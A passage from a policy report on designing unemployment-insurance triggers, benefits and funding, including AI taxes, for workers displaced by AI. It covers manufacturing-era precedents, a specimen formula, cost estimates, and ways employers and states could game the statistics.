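| State | About two weeks later | Considerable, especially for small changes | Workers in a struggling town in a healthy state |
| Local | Later still | High, and estimates depend heavily on models | Displaced workers scattered across many places |
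| Occupational | With the national data | Very high for small occupations | People who have never worked, and those whose last job was a stopgap in another field |

Chodorow-Reich and colleagues compared national and state versions of the Sahm rule by looking at how each state's unemployment rate changed in the six months after the trigger fired. With the national version, state unemployment rose by at least one more percentage point in about half the cases and never fell. With state versions, it often stayed flat or fell, even with the threshold doubled to 1 percentage point. Some of these false alarms arose because the initial state figures differed from the revised ones. The national version also missed few of the steep rises that the state versions caught, so the researchers recommend using a national trigger to start benefits early.

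That advice is based on two recessions that hit most of the country at about the same time. A national trigger would miss more if AI displaced workers in insurance cities one year and software cities the next. A state trigger can still help determine how large an expansion should be, since an error of a few tenths of a point matters less for that decision than for whether to begin one.

The area that sets off the trigger can differ from the area that gets the benefits. A national trigger can open benefits everywhere, which treats two clerks on opposite sides of a state line the same but also pays people in places that have lost few jobs. State triggers follow local need more closely, but AEI objects that automatic benefits during the pandemic would have been far larger and longer-lasting in Democratic-leaning states than in Republican-leaning ones. Local triggers raise the same political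 objection on a smaller scale and create a temptation to redraw areas so that they qualify.

An occupational trigger has boundary problems too. A displaced claims clerk who takes a shop job for two months and loses it counts as an unemployed shop worker. The law would have to let her qualify through an earlier job, and the agency would need her work history to verify that job.

### Manufacturing from 2000 to 2007

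The closest historical parallel to a large structural job loss during moderate national unemployment is the decline in American manufacturing jobs in the early 2000s. Factory employment fell from about 17.3 million in 2000 to 13.9 million in 2007, or about a fifth. The national unemployment rate rose from 4 percent to a peak of 6.3 percent in June 2003, then returned to about 4.5 percent by late 2006, partly because a housing boom created other jobs.

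The Sahm rule would have triggered in mid-2001 because of the recession. A national test set at 5.5 percent unemployment would have stayed on from about the end of 2001 until the summer of 2004. Most of the factory jobs lost over the period had gone by then, so this test would have done better than critics of cause-blind triggers might expect. But the extra weeks of benefits would have ended across the country at once, including in places still losing factory jobs.

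Michigan's experience was close to that of the hypothetical state whose unemployment rate jumps to 7 percent. Its rate was below 4 percent in 2000, reached about 7 percent in 2003 and stayed near that level through 2007. If Michigan had used the optional EB trigger, it would have failed the look-back test by 2005, even though its labor market had not recovered.

A trigger based on the unemployment gap would also have failed, though less obviously. Unemployment among people whose last job was in manufacturing rose from about 3.5 percent in 2000 to 6.7 percent in 2002, well above the national rate. By 2006 it had fallen to about 4.2 percent, below the national rate again, even though the jobs had not come back. Former factory workers had found other work, retired or stopped looking, so they no longer counted as unemployed manufacturing workers. A gap between exposed and other occupations could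 close in the same way after AI had permanently eliminated the jobs.

The share of people aged 25 to 54 in work shows the damage better than the unemployment rate does. It fell from about 81.5 percent in 2000 to under 79 percent in 2003, and had recovered to only about 80 percent by 2007, when unemployment looked normal. Factory closures were only part of the reason, but an exit rule based on this share would not have counted those years as a full recovery.

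### A specimen rule

In the following intermediate rule, general labour market conditions trigger benefits, and evidence of AI displacement can only add to them. All numbers are illustrative.

1. **General weeks.** A state offers 1.3 extra weeks of UI for every 0.1 points by which its three-month average unemployment rate exceeds 5.0 percent, up to 52 weeks at 9.0 percent.
2. **Early start.** When the national Sahm reading exceeds 0.3 points, every state offers at least 2.6 weeks for each further 0.1 points, up to 13 weeks at a reading of 0.8.
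3. **AI supplement.** A statistical agency measures how far the unemployment gap between exposed and other occupations has widened since the three years before the law took effect, after allowing for the normal effect of a downturn. At 0.5 points or less there is no supplement. Between 0.5 and 1.0 points the supplement grows in proportion, until it doubles the general weeks, adding no more than 13.
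4. **Soft landing.** A claimant keeps the number of weeks available when her regular benefits ran out, even if the state's number later falls, and gets any later increase.
5. **Recovery or lasting loss.** Once a state has offered extra weeks for 24 months, the agency starts a monthly comparison between the share of its 25- to 54-year-olds in work, averaged over the past year, and the share in the year before the extra weeks began. If the share is within 1 point of its old level, the weeks simply follow the scale down to zero. If it is lower than that, the state keeps at least 13 weeks open however far unemployment falls, and offers claimants the kind of help suited to jobs that will not return. This status ends when the share recovers, or after three years unless legislators renew it.

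In symbols, let U be the state's average unemployment rate, S the national Sahm reading and A the widening of the gap. The general weeks G are the largest of 13 × (U − 5.0), 26 × (S − 0.3) and zero, subject to the caps above. With a = (A − 0.5) / 0.5, limited to values between 0 and 1, the total is

G + a × min(G, 13),

rounded to the nearest week.

At unemployment rates between 5.5 and 8.5 percent, the general scale offers the same number of weeks on average as the tiers in the 2025 bill, but the number changes gradually instead of in steps. An error of 0.1 points in a state's unemployment rate changes the offer by about a week, while under the bill it could change the offer by 13 weeks. The rule uses national data to start extensions early and state data to set their length, because each works best for that purpose.

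On the slow climb, with every state following the national path, the early start begins in month 9 with one week. A Sahm reading stuck at 0.48, previously a near miss, provides five weeks from month 14. The general scale then provides more, reaching 18 weeks by month 60. Once started, the 2025 bill would be more generous until about month 50. If labour force participation among 25- to 54-year-olds stays at 83 percent and their unemployment rises with everyone else's, the rule identifies a lasting loss in month 39.

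In the state that jumps to 7 percent, the rule offers 13 extra weeks in the second month and 26 from the third. On the same assumptions, the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work falls by about 2.5 points, so the state moves to lasting-loss status after two years, about when EB would have shut off. If many of the jobless then gave up looking and unemployment dropped to 5 percent, the general scale would offer nothing, but 13 weeks would remain available to those still searching. Based on Michigan's figures, the general scale would have offered roughly 25 weeks every year from 2003 to 2007.

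Random movements in the AI gap do little harm. When national unemployment is 4 percent and every state is below 5, there are no general weeks of benefits to double, so a false reading adds no benefits. At 6 percent national unemployment, a false reading of 0.6 points would add about three weeks to the basic 13 weeks. A real widening of 1.0 point would usually add most or all of the extra 13 weeks.

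### Weaknesses of the specimen rule

The specimen rule still has the most serious gap in the intermediate design, because clerks displaced while their state's unemployment rate stays below 5 percent would get no extra weeks of benefits. Lowering the threshold to 4 percent would reach many of them, but much of the country would then receive extended benefits in ordinary years.

The gradual early start also makes small false alarms more common. In July 2024, the Sahm reading of 0.53 would have triggered at least six extra weeks of UI in every state, and the reading of 0.27 the following February would have ended them for new claimants. That mistake would have been fairly cheap because it would only have added weeks of UI.

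A state with chronically high unemployment would offer extra weeks indefinitely, as Canada's worst-off regions do. The renewal clause would not prevent this, because it limits only the status of lasting loss and not the general scale. Drafters could reduce the extra weeks after five years, but some claimants would then get less time on benefits in a job market as bad as the one that triggered the extra weeks.

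The employment test may be misleading about why people are out of work, because the share of 25- to 54-year-olds with jobs can also fall when more of them are studying, ill or caring for relatives. In a small state, even a yearly average will be noisy. Using everyone over 16 would give a larger sample but a worse measure, because the share of that group with jobs falls as the population ages.

Changes to the survey could also alter benefits even if the labour market stayed the same. The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to let households respond online, and warns that people may answer questions about job searches differently there. It proposes running the new version alongside the old one for about 18 months to check. If the switch raised measured unemployment by 0.2 points, every state above 5 percent would offer two or three more weeks of benefits, unless the law required the agency to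 adjust the scale.

Finally, few claimants could work out from five clauses and four statistics how long their benefits would last. The agency could spare them the calculation by publishing the number of weeks for each state every month, but they would still be unsure of next month's figure. Before any legislature adopts such a scale, someone should test it on past data for every state, as Chodorow-Reich and colleagues did with theirs, because a scale that gives reasonable results on three invented paths may not do so on real data.

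## Choosing what expands and how to pay for it

The specimen rule adds weeks of unemployment insurance (UI). Weeks are the easiest thing for a trigger to expand, but adding them doesn't help a graduate who never qualified for UI or a clerk who has taken a pay cut. A trigger could also raise weekly payments, cover people UI normally excludes, or start wage insurance, retraining or payments to everyone. The right choice depends largely on whether the lost jobs are likely to return.

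### Matching the payment to the loss

| What expands | If the jobs are likely to return | If they are not | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks of UI | Carries people until hiring picks up | Buys time to change occupation, then runs out | People without a UI claim |
| Weekly amount | Supports spending from the first week | Makes a low benefit easier to live on, but adds no time | People without a UI claim |
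| Eligibility | Reaches graduates and gig workers during a hiring freeze | Does the same, though a short allowance may end too soon | People who have stopped looking for work |
| Wage insurance | May draw people into worse jobs shortly before their old ones return | Softens a permanent pay cut | Anyone who finds no job |
| Retraining | Often outlasts the slump | Helps if employers want the new skill | People close to retirement |
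| Payments to everyone | Goes mostly to people who still have work | Supports people who may never find a job | Almost no one, which makes it expensive |

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues for relying on UI because it already exists in all 50 states, while a new universal programme would have to work out its own rules and oversight. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, see the same advantage and add that UI officials need not determine whether AI caused a job loss. But they doubt that six months of benefits is long enough for someone whose occupation is shrinking. They cite an estimate by Braxton and Taska that technological change accounts for nearly half of the average fall in earnings after a job loss, because people who lack the skills for new jobs in their occupation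 take lower-paid work in another.

A trigger adds to a state's regular benefits, so the total a worker can receive also depends on what the state normally offers. The U.S. Senate's October 2026 draft of the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits by January 2028. A Florida worker who now gets 12 weeks would get 14 more, even if no trigger ever fired. Most triggered extensions add fewer weeks than that in their first tier.

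The Jobseeker Allowance in the 2025 bill could serve as both a standing benefit and a stabilizer. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the weekly payment would increase when unemployment is high. A graduate could claim the basic amount at any time, and the trigger would only determine how much to add.

### Longer benefits, job search and spending

The usual objection to longer benefits is that people will put off taking a job. In 2019, Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis tested this using errors in the unemployment statistics. During the Great Recession, a state's published unemployment rate helped determine how many weeks of benefits it offered, but later revisions showed that some of those rates had been wrong. Because of these errors, some states had offered longer benefits than others whose labour markets were just as weak, and their unemployment was hardly any higher.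 The economists concluded that raising the maximum from 26 to 99 weeks had added at most 0.3 percentage points to the unemployment rate.

Missouri's experience is less reassuring. The state cut the maximum duration of benefits by 16 weeks in 2011, and Johnston and Mas compared people who claimed just before the cut with people who claimed just after. For each week removed, people spent about 0.45 fewer weeks on benefits and 0.25 fewer weeks out of work. If adding weeks has an equal and opposite effect, 13 extra weeks would keep the average claimant out of work for about three weeks longer. Johnston and Mas calculated that the cut lowered Missouri's unemployment rate by almost one percentage point, which is hard to reconcile with the national result.

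Both studies cover a period when jobs were scarce. If AI displaces clerks while other employers are hiring, longer benefits could delay a return to work by more than the national study suggests. Dynan and colleagues cite research by Marinescu and Skandalis showing that people search harder, and accept lower pay, as their benefits near an end. That is an argument against a long extension for clerks who could easily find similar jobs. But a clerk whose occupation is disappearing may take the first poorly paid job available if her benefits are short, when a few more months of benefits would have let her qualify for a better one.

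The evidence on spending favours longer benefits over larger ones. Ganong and Noel used anonymized bank records to follow people through unemployment, and reported in 2019 that their spending fell by about 12 percent when benefits ran out. People knew months in advance when they would lose this income, but had not saved enough to prepare for it. Ganong and Noel estimated that extending benefits does about four times as much to steady spending as raising the weekly amount.

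Larger payments still have a role when demand is weak. Ganong, Greig and colleagues also used bank records to study the pandemic supplements of $600 and $300 a week. Because the supplement was a flat sum, it replaced a much larger share of a low-paid worker's wage, so they could compare workers by the share it replaced, as well as the weeks before and after each change. The supplements had a large effect on spending and a small effect on how quickly people found jobs. A designer with limited money should probably add weeks first, and keep weekly supplements for deep slumps and for states whose maximum benefit is very low. In Mississippi, a clerk who earned $1,000 a week would get at most $235 a week, which is too little to live on however long it lasts.

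### Wage insurance and retraining

Wage insurance starts paying when a worker takes a new job and UI stops. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers aged 50 and over could receive half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. The payments could not exceed $10,000 in total, and the new job could pay no more than $50,000 a year. For the clerk who went from $1,000 a week to $700, half the difference is $150, so she would reach the cap after about 67 weeks. A programmer whose salary fell from $130,000 to $90,000 would get nothing, which would be a serious limitation in a programme for AI displacement.

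In a 2024 study, Hyman, Kovak and Leive used the age limit to measure the effect, comparing workers who were just old enough to qualify when they lost their jobs with workers who were just too young. Those who qualified were about 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed over the next two years. They also earned more in total over the longer run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The economists estimated that the programme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. This is good evidence for people around 50, but a worker of 25 has more to lose by settling early for a poor job.

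A Canadian experiment with a stronger design found a weaker effect. In the 1990s, the Earnings Supplement Project offered a randomly chosen group of displaced workers 75 percent of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised the share who found one in time by only 4.4 percentage points and barely reduced UI claims. About one in five people who received the offer ever drew a payment. Many of them would have taken the same job anyway, so the supplement raised their income without speeding up their return to work.

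Germany introduced a similar payment for older unemployed people in 2003, covering half of the drop in net pay. Few eligible people used it, partly because many didn't know about it, and evaluators found no clear effect on employment. An automatic programme could avoid the awareness problem by enrolling people from wage records, but the Canadian group knew about the offer and still responded only modestly. Wage insurance is therefore easier to justify as compensation for a lasting pay cut than as a way to get people back to work.

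The programme also faces a fairness objection. Two people at the same call centre might both earn $700, but only the former claims clerk would get another $150. Dynan and colleagues suggest that funding the programme with a tax on employed workers would make it explicit insurance, covering the call centre's other staff if they lost their own jobs. They would also consider extending eligibility to everyone who loses a job for structural reasons, using mass layoffs, falling employment in the occupation or a large pay cut as evidence. None of these tests requires proof that AI was responsible.

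Retraining is harder to expand on short notice. Dynan and colleagues report the best results from programmes that screen applicants, teach skills for industries hiring locally and help with practical obstacles to work. A trigger can release money in a month, but a college needs longer to find teachers and employers. Relative to GDP, the United States spends less than a fifth of the advanced-economy average on training and employment services, so it has few good programmes to enlarge. One solution is to fund a small number permanently and use the trigger to fund more places in them.

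### Marinescu's and Litan's plans

*Resilient by Design* (Marinescu, 2025) combines several of these payments in two tiers. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would temporarily give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. It suits a future in which AI causes short bursts of unemployment and people can move to other sectors. The second, the Digital Dividend, would be a small cash payment to everyone, with no work conditions, financed by a tax on the digital sector. It could grow into a much larger income guarantee.

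The two tiers would operate side by side, and the dividend would grow if there were a lasting shortage of jobs across the whole economy. Marinescu argues that discouraging work would also be less of a concern then, because pushing people to search harder cannot create jobs. A lasting shortage is a sensible condition, and a stricter one than high unemployment, since in a recession jobs are scarce for a year or two and then return.

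To apply it automatically, a statute would have to express job scarcity as a number. The specimen rule's recovery test could be a starting point. A national version might enlarge the dividend when the share of 25- to 54-year-olds in work had been at least 3 points below its old level for three years and vacancies had not risen. The figures are illustrative. The vacancy condition matters because a fall in employment alongside many vacancies would suggest that people lacked the right skills, which is a reason to expand the first tier instead.

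A larger dividend would cost far more than any other change a trigger might make. The country has roughly 270 million adults, so paying each of them $50 a month would cost $162 billion a year. By comparison, regular UI costs about $47 billion a year if 1.85 million people draw $492 every week. At $1,000 a month, the dividend would cost $3.2 trillion a year, or around a tenth of GDP. It would be unwise to let one statistical test commit that much money without a vote. It would be better for the trigger to make modest increases and require legislators to vote on larger ones.

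The first tier would also need a way to decide which workers AI had displaced, such as Leibenluft's presumptions by occupation.

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, by the economist Robert Litan for Brookings, takes a different approach and estimates the costs of insuring workers against disruption caused by AI. In 2001, Litan and Lori Kletzer had proposed wage insurance that would pay half of a displaced worker's lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, to people who had held their old job for at least two years. The payments would have ended two years after the layoff, whenever the new job began. This would have given workers a reason to find a job quickly, since someone who took six months would have received only 18 months of payments.

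The cost of that older kind of insurance depends mainly on who qualifies. If 500,000 people a year each lost $300 a week in wages and received half of that loss in benefits for 18 months, the program would cost $5.9 billion a year. If officials could not separate AI displacement from other causes and two million people qualified, it would cost $23.4 billion a year. Narrow eligibility saves money on benefits but requires the case-by-case certification that made TAA slow.

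### What one expansion would cost

Suppose unemployment is 6 percent in every state for a year and the unemployment gap between exposed and other occupations has widened by one percentage point. The specimen rule would provide 13 general weeks and 13 more as an AI supplement. The table gives a rough cost, based on the current average payment and assumed values for the other inputs.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
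|---|---|---|
| People starting regular UI in the year | 6.4 million now, if claims average 15 weeks, plus a quarter | 8 million |
| People who use up regular benefits | 40%, up from 36% now | 3.2 million |
| General weeks drawn | 9 of the 13 on average | 28.8 million weeks |
| Cost of general weeks | $492 a week | $14.2 billion |
| People still out of work afterwards | 55% | 1.76 million |
| Supplementary weeks drawn | 8 of the 13 on average | 14.1 million weeks |
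| Cost of AI supplement | $492 a week | $6.9 billion |
| Total | | $21.1 billion |

The number of weeks people draw is the weakest assumption. Applying Missouri's 0.45 to the general weeks alone gives 5.9 extra weeks for each of the 8 million claimants and raises the cost from $14.2 billion to $23 billion. That is probably too high, because Missouri's claimants faced a much worse job market than one with 6 percent unemployment. The average payment may be too low, since workers exposed to AI tend to be well paid and would often receive their state's maximum benefit. But recipients owe federal income tax on UI, so the government would recover part of the money.

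For comparison, paying a weekly $250 Jobseeker Allowance to an average of two million people over a year would cost $26 billion. Helping people whom UI excludes could therefore cost more than it would to double the length of benefits for those it covers. Retraining 300,000 people, at TAA's average cost of $13,623 per person, would cost $4.1 billion.

### Borrowing, payroll taxes, general revenue or a tax on AI

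Borrowing is the best way to pay for a temporary expansion. It puts money into the economy during the slump without taking any out, and $21.1 billion is less than 0.1 percent of GDP. But if displacement lasts, the government would borrow every year with no recovery in which to repay the debt. A law could therefore allow borrowing for the first two or three years and then require a permanent source of revenue.

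A payroll tax would fit the way UI is already funded. There are about 154 million covered workers, so $21.1 billion comes to $137 each, more than three times the current federal maximum of $42. If the expansion were active in three years out of ten, a permanent tax of about $41 per worker a year would cover it, and the government could build up the fund in good years. But a payroll tax makes employing people more expensive relative to using AI. The increase would be tiny for a clerk earning $52,000 a year, but it would work against the goal of limiting displacement.

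General revenue spreads the cost across all taxpayers, or across those with high incomes if Congress prefers. This source becomes less secure if AI shifts income away from wages. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. The profits are at companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Those three, Amazon and Meta received a total of $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

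Taxing AI directly appeals because it would make the companies that benefit pay for the harm. Ramzanali's options range from taxes on data centres' electricity to a surcharge on employers for each worker they displace. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would put the proceeds of its technology tax into a trust fund for workers (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). Narrower taxes raise less, however. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes a House bill that would charge large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. Its sponsor expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, about a twelfth of the cost of the specimen expansion.

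Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of Brookings, whom Leddy quotes, argue that a specific AI tax "would likely do far less than its supporters hope". They would raise taxes on all capital instead, because they expect AI's gains to go to capital. This is the stronger option for lasting displacement because no one has to decide which products count as AI. The Tax Foundation also prefers to tax the profits from AI, partly because it fears that taxing data centres would drive investment abroad.

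### A tax that rises with unemployment

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would tax large AI companies and automatically raise the rate as unemployment rose. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the bill, H.R. 10044, on August 6, 2026.

A company would pay a tax equal to the larger of two amounts: 2 percent of the market value of the tokens (small units of text or other data) its models process, or 3 percent of what it earns from AI services, including certain dealings with affiliated companies. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that these starting rates would apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less. Above that level, both rates would rise by formula.

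Suppose a company earns $12 billion from AI services and processes tokens worth $10 billion. It would owe $200 million under the token calculation and $360 million under the revenue calculation, so it pays the larger amount. The token calculation produces the larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. That could happen if a company gave away access to a chatbot or bundled it with other software, so the token calculation works mainly as a backstop.

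PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by a policy-tracking service, identifies the unemployment measure as U-4, which adds discouraged workers to the official count. These are people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none is available. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point above the official rate, so with unemployment at 4.0 percent the tax's starting rates would apply today. U-4 suits lasting displacement better than the official rate does, because the tax would not fall merely when discouraged workers stopped looking. It would still miss people who stopped looking for other reasons.

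The money would go to a Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department, which would give grants to states, cities, schools and non-profit organizations to hire people for work such as child care and building homes. PRIA reports that the jobs would have to be full-time, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to a fifth of the money could pay for training. In a survey of 12,000 Americans that Dynan and colleagues cite, 39 percent said they would prefer guaranteed public jobs if robots and AI did almost all paid work, while 31 percent would prefer a monthly payment to every adult.

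According to Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the rule differs for models that anyone can download and run: the company using the model would owe the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. This brings back the attribution problem. An insurer that ran such a model while its staff shrank from 100 clerks to 70 would have a strong incentive to describe the model as a way to improve service.

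Whether a tax of this kind stabilizes the economy depends on when the government spends the money. Ordinary taxes cushion a slump because receipts fall with income, but a tax whose rate rises with unemployment takes more. Suppose, using invented figures, that taxable AI revenue is $200 billion and the 3 percent rate raises $6 billion. In a recession, revenue falls to $180 billion and the rate doubles to 6 percent, which is also an invented figure. Receipts rise to $10.8 billion, so the tax takes $4.8 billion more from companies and their customers.

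Suppose also that each dollar of tax reduces total spending by 40 cents, because companies pay part of it out of savings, while each dollar of grants adds a dollar.

| How the government pays for $4.8 billion of extra grants | Effect on spending in the slump year |
|---|---|
| Borrows, and spends at once | +$4.8 billion |
| Raises the AI tax, and spends at once | +$2.9 billion |
| Raises the AI tax, and spends the following year | −$1.9 billion |

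The third case is a real danger because organizations must apply for competitive grants, win them and then hire. A drafter could avoid it by letting the fund borrow from the Treasury when unemployment rises and repay the loan from later receipts, as states already do when their UI accounts run short. The tax rate could then rise later or not at all.

The sponsors also hope the tax will save jobs by offsetting the tax advantages of automation, but a higher rate in a slump would barely weaken an employer's incentive to automate. If software that costs $10,000 a year replaces a $52,000-a-year clerk, raising the tax from 3 to 6 percent adds $300 a year to the software's price, and the employer still saves more than $41,000.

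A tax rate that rises with unemployment makes more sense if AI displaces workers while the economy is growing. AI companies' sales would then be rising too, and taxing more of that income would do little harm to demand. The rising rate makes less sense in an ordinary recession, when unemployment would raise the tax even though AI didn't cause the job losses.

A trigger that doesn't depend on why jobs were lost is therefore riskier for a tax than for a benefit. A drafter could reduce the risk by letting the tax rate rise only when AI companies' revenue is also growing.

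### What lasting displacement does to the budget

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI might change the federal budget over 30 years under four scenarios. They start from the Congressional Budget Office's projection that federal debt will grow from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent. The last column shows how far below 175 percent the debt would be if Congress changed nothing.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth a year | Effect on work | Who receives the extra income | Debt after 30 years |
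|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 39 points lower |
| Unequal growth | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, labour force participation 1 point lower | The top fifth | About 49 points lower |
| Major permanent displacement | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49 points lower |

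The budget improves in every case, even when millions of people lose their jobs. The increase in economic growth is twice as large in the last scenario as in the second, yet debt falls by the same amount because the government taxes capital more lightly. Dynan and colleagues put the average tax rate on the extra capital income at about 15 percent, compared with 25.9 percent on all income in the top fifth. If workers in the top fifth shared the gains, debt would be 94 points lower.

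These are favourable assumptions. In both displacement scenarios, other workers or machines make up for all the lost labour, so displacement does not reduce GDP. The estimates also leave out the additional means-tested benefits that jobless people would claim. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from federal spending growing more slowly than GDP. Dynan and colleagues warn that this improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually let much of that spending keep pace with GDP.

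Even so, the figures are useful for judging the scale of a stabilizer's cost. In the third scenario, an extra 1 percent of the labour force, about 1.7 million people, is unemployed. Paying each of them $492 a week would cost $44 billion a year, roughly 0.14 percent of GDP. Over 30 years, that would add about 4 percentage points to the debt-to-GDP ratio if interest rates stayed close to the growth rate. In the fourth scenario, about 10 million people are out of work, and the same payment would cost about 0.8 percent of GDP a year once the full effect was reached.

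The country could afford either programme if AI delivered the growth. But the growth might not come, or might come years after the layoffs, and under current law much of it would become capital income, which is lightly taxed. A permanent benefit for displaced workers therefore needs a tax that covers capital income, while a temporary one does not.

### What state systems must be able to do

A trigger is of little use if payments arrive months late, as many did in 2020. Within a few weeks, new UI claims jumped from under 300,000 a week to more than 6 million, and state agencies with decades-old software could not keep up. Under federal standards, states should make 87 percent of first payments within two or three weeks, but many fell far short. Using bank records, Farrell, Ganong and colleagues found that people who waited for benefits cut their spending by about 20 percent, while those paid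 promptly spent more than before.

The systems also limited what Congress could offer. Legislators had considered replacing each worker's full wage, but many states could not calculate a different supplement for each person, so everyone received $600. Many low-paid workers got more than they had earned. Many states took weeks or months to open the new programme for self-employed people, because they had no earnings records for these workers and had to build a separate application.

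AI displacement would probably arrive more slowly than the pandemic layoffs, so the volume of claims is a smaller worry than the complexity of the rules. To run the specimen rule, a state would need to:

- read the number of weeks from a table the federal agency publishes each month, without reprogramming;
- move claimants from regular to extended benefits without a new application;
- keep each claimant's guaranteed number of weeks on file when the state's number later falls.

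Other payments would be harder to administer. A Jobseeker Allowance needs a way to verify identity without a wage record, partly to prevent fraud. Tax returns could show self-employed people's past income. Wage insurance is difficult because employers report wages quarterly and the records arrive months later. A state could pay the clerk $150 a week based on her first pay slips, then correct the amount when her employer's report came in.

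States have little reason to build these systems in good times, when federal grants for administration shrink along with the number of claims. A stabilizer law should therefore pay for them before any trigger fires and require each state to test them every year with made-up claimants. A state that failed could fall back on a flat weekly supplement, which is less accurate but which every state has paid before.

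## Guarding against manipulation and data failure

Once benefits or taxes depend on a statistic, employers, states, AI companies, claimants and governments all have reasons to influence it. Few can alter the figure directly, but most can change an input to it, such as the stated cause of a layoff or the boundary of an area. A trigger can also fail without any manipulation if the figure it needs is unavailable.

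### Employers and the label on a layoff

Some employers already exaggerate AI's role in layoffs to impress investors, and others play it down. Taxes or benefits tied to the reported cause would give them a stronger reason to prefer one label. In a hypothetical case, an insurer dismisses 30 clerks and must report the cause. The law might tax the insurer $2,000 for each AI layoff. It might also pay to retrain workers displaced by AI, which would save the insurer $1,000 per clerk in severance.

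| Rule | Insurer reports AI | Insurer reports another cause | More profitable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax only | −$60,000 | $0 | Another cause |
| Retraining only | +$30,000 | $0 | AI |
| Both | −$30,000 | $0 | Another cause |

None of these amounts depends on the real cause of the layoffs. With both rules in place, the insurer would want to hide AI's role and its former clerks would want to prove it, so officials would have to investigate each group, as they did with Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions.

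Audits and fines can change the calculation. If auditors detect a share q of false reports, and an employer they catch owes the tax T plus a penalty P, hiding the cause stops being profitable when

q × (T + P) > T, or P > T × (1 − q) / q.

With a $2,000 tax, if auditors detect one false report in ten, the penalty has to exceed $18,000 per worker to deter false reporting. If they detect one in four, it has to exceed $6,000.

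This assumes that an auditor can prove a report false. When the insurer in the earlier example cut 44 jobs, AI's share was either 55 or 68 percent depending on the order in which the causes were counted, so an employer could defend a wide range of answers. A better form would ask for facts, such as which software the firm bought, which tasks the software now does and how the volume of work changed. Auditors can use invoices and usage logs to disprove false answers, and statisticians can then estimate how many of the job cuts AI caused.

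An employer can also avoid a layoff tax without lying, by not replacing people who leave, which mostly hurts those looking for a first job.

### Experience rating and contested claims

American employers already pay for layoffs through experience rating, which raises their unemployment insurance (UI) tax rate as former workers draw benefits. Suppose a firm pays UI tax on the first $10,000 of wages for each of its 100 workers. If layoffs raise its rate from 2 to 4 percent, it owes another $20,000 a year.

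The programme's designers in the 1930s wanted to discourage layoffs and to have employers, who know why a worker left, challenge false claims. *Employer Contestations and Access to Unemployment Insurance* (Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth, 2026) cites older research suggesting that experience rating did reduce layoffs. No other rich democracy finances UI this way.

When a worker claims unemployment insurance (UI), the state asks her former employer why she left. If their accounts differ, the state examines the evidence and decides. Washington state offers a test of how employers use their influence over these decisions. It charged every employer the same UI tax rate for 13 years, then in 1985 introduced experience rating, which ties an employer's rate to its former workers' claims. Anderson and Meyer estimated that the change may have reduced the rate of UI claims by 10 to 18 percent. Denials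 based on the reason for leaving, which employers are best placed to influence, rose by 51 to 66 percent.

Those figures don't show how many of the denied workers deserved benefits. More recent evidence suggests that some employer contests block or delay valid claims. In a national survey by Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth, about a quarter of UI applicants said their employer had contested their claim, and 36 percent of them received benefits anyway. Workers with a college degree were 31 percent less likely to report a contest.

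*Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-up* (Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury, 2022) found far fewer disputes in Washington's records for 2005 to 2013, with employers disagreeing with the worker's account in only about 4 percent of cases. Some of the difference probably comes from the sample, which covered people likely to be eligible, and some survey respondents may have mistaken a routine inquiry for a contest. But the records also show that employers contest less when experience rating gives them less reason to, and that workers claim less often after layoffs from firms that contest more.

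Contested claims can therefore affect a trigger as well as individual workers. Suppose a state's insured unemployment rate (IUR) would be exactly 5 percent without employers' challenges, the level that the mandatory trigger for Extended Benefits (EB) requires. If those challenges reduced the number of claimants by 10 percent, the IUR would be 4.5 percent and the trigger would stay off.

To discourage employers from contesting claims, a drafter could stop charging them for claims filed while expanded benefits are in effect. Full federal funding of the extra weeks wouldn't be enough, because employers contest the original claim months before anyone reaches those weeks. States paused experience rating during the pandemic, and Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth found markedly fewer contests in that period. The drawback is that layoffs would cost employers less during a slump.

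Even without contesting claims, an employer can reduce its charges in ways that leave no record. The Niskanen Center's *Creating a more dynamic unemployment insurance system* describes employers making conditions worse so that unwanted staff quit, and not telling laid-off workers about UI. It adds that experience rating makes firms hire fewer people, especially at entry level. A surcharge on AI layoffs would probably have the same effect.

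### States and the boundaries of an area

States gain when a trigger brings federal money to their residents. They may be able to choose the area over which unemployment is measured, even though they can't easily change the rate itself. For example, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) generally limits adults without dependants to three months of food assistance in three years unless they work or train for about 20 hours a week. Until 2025, a state could have this limit waived in any area whose unemployment rate over 24 months averaged at least 20 percent above the national rate, and it could combine counties to form the area.

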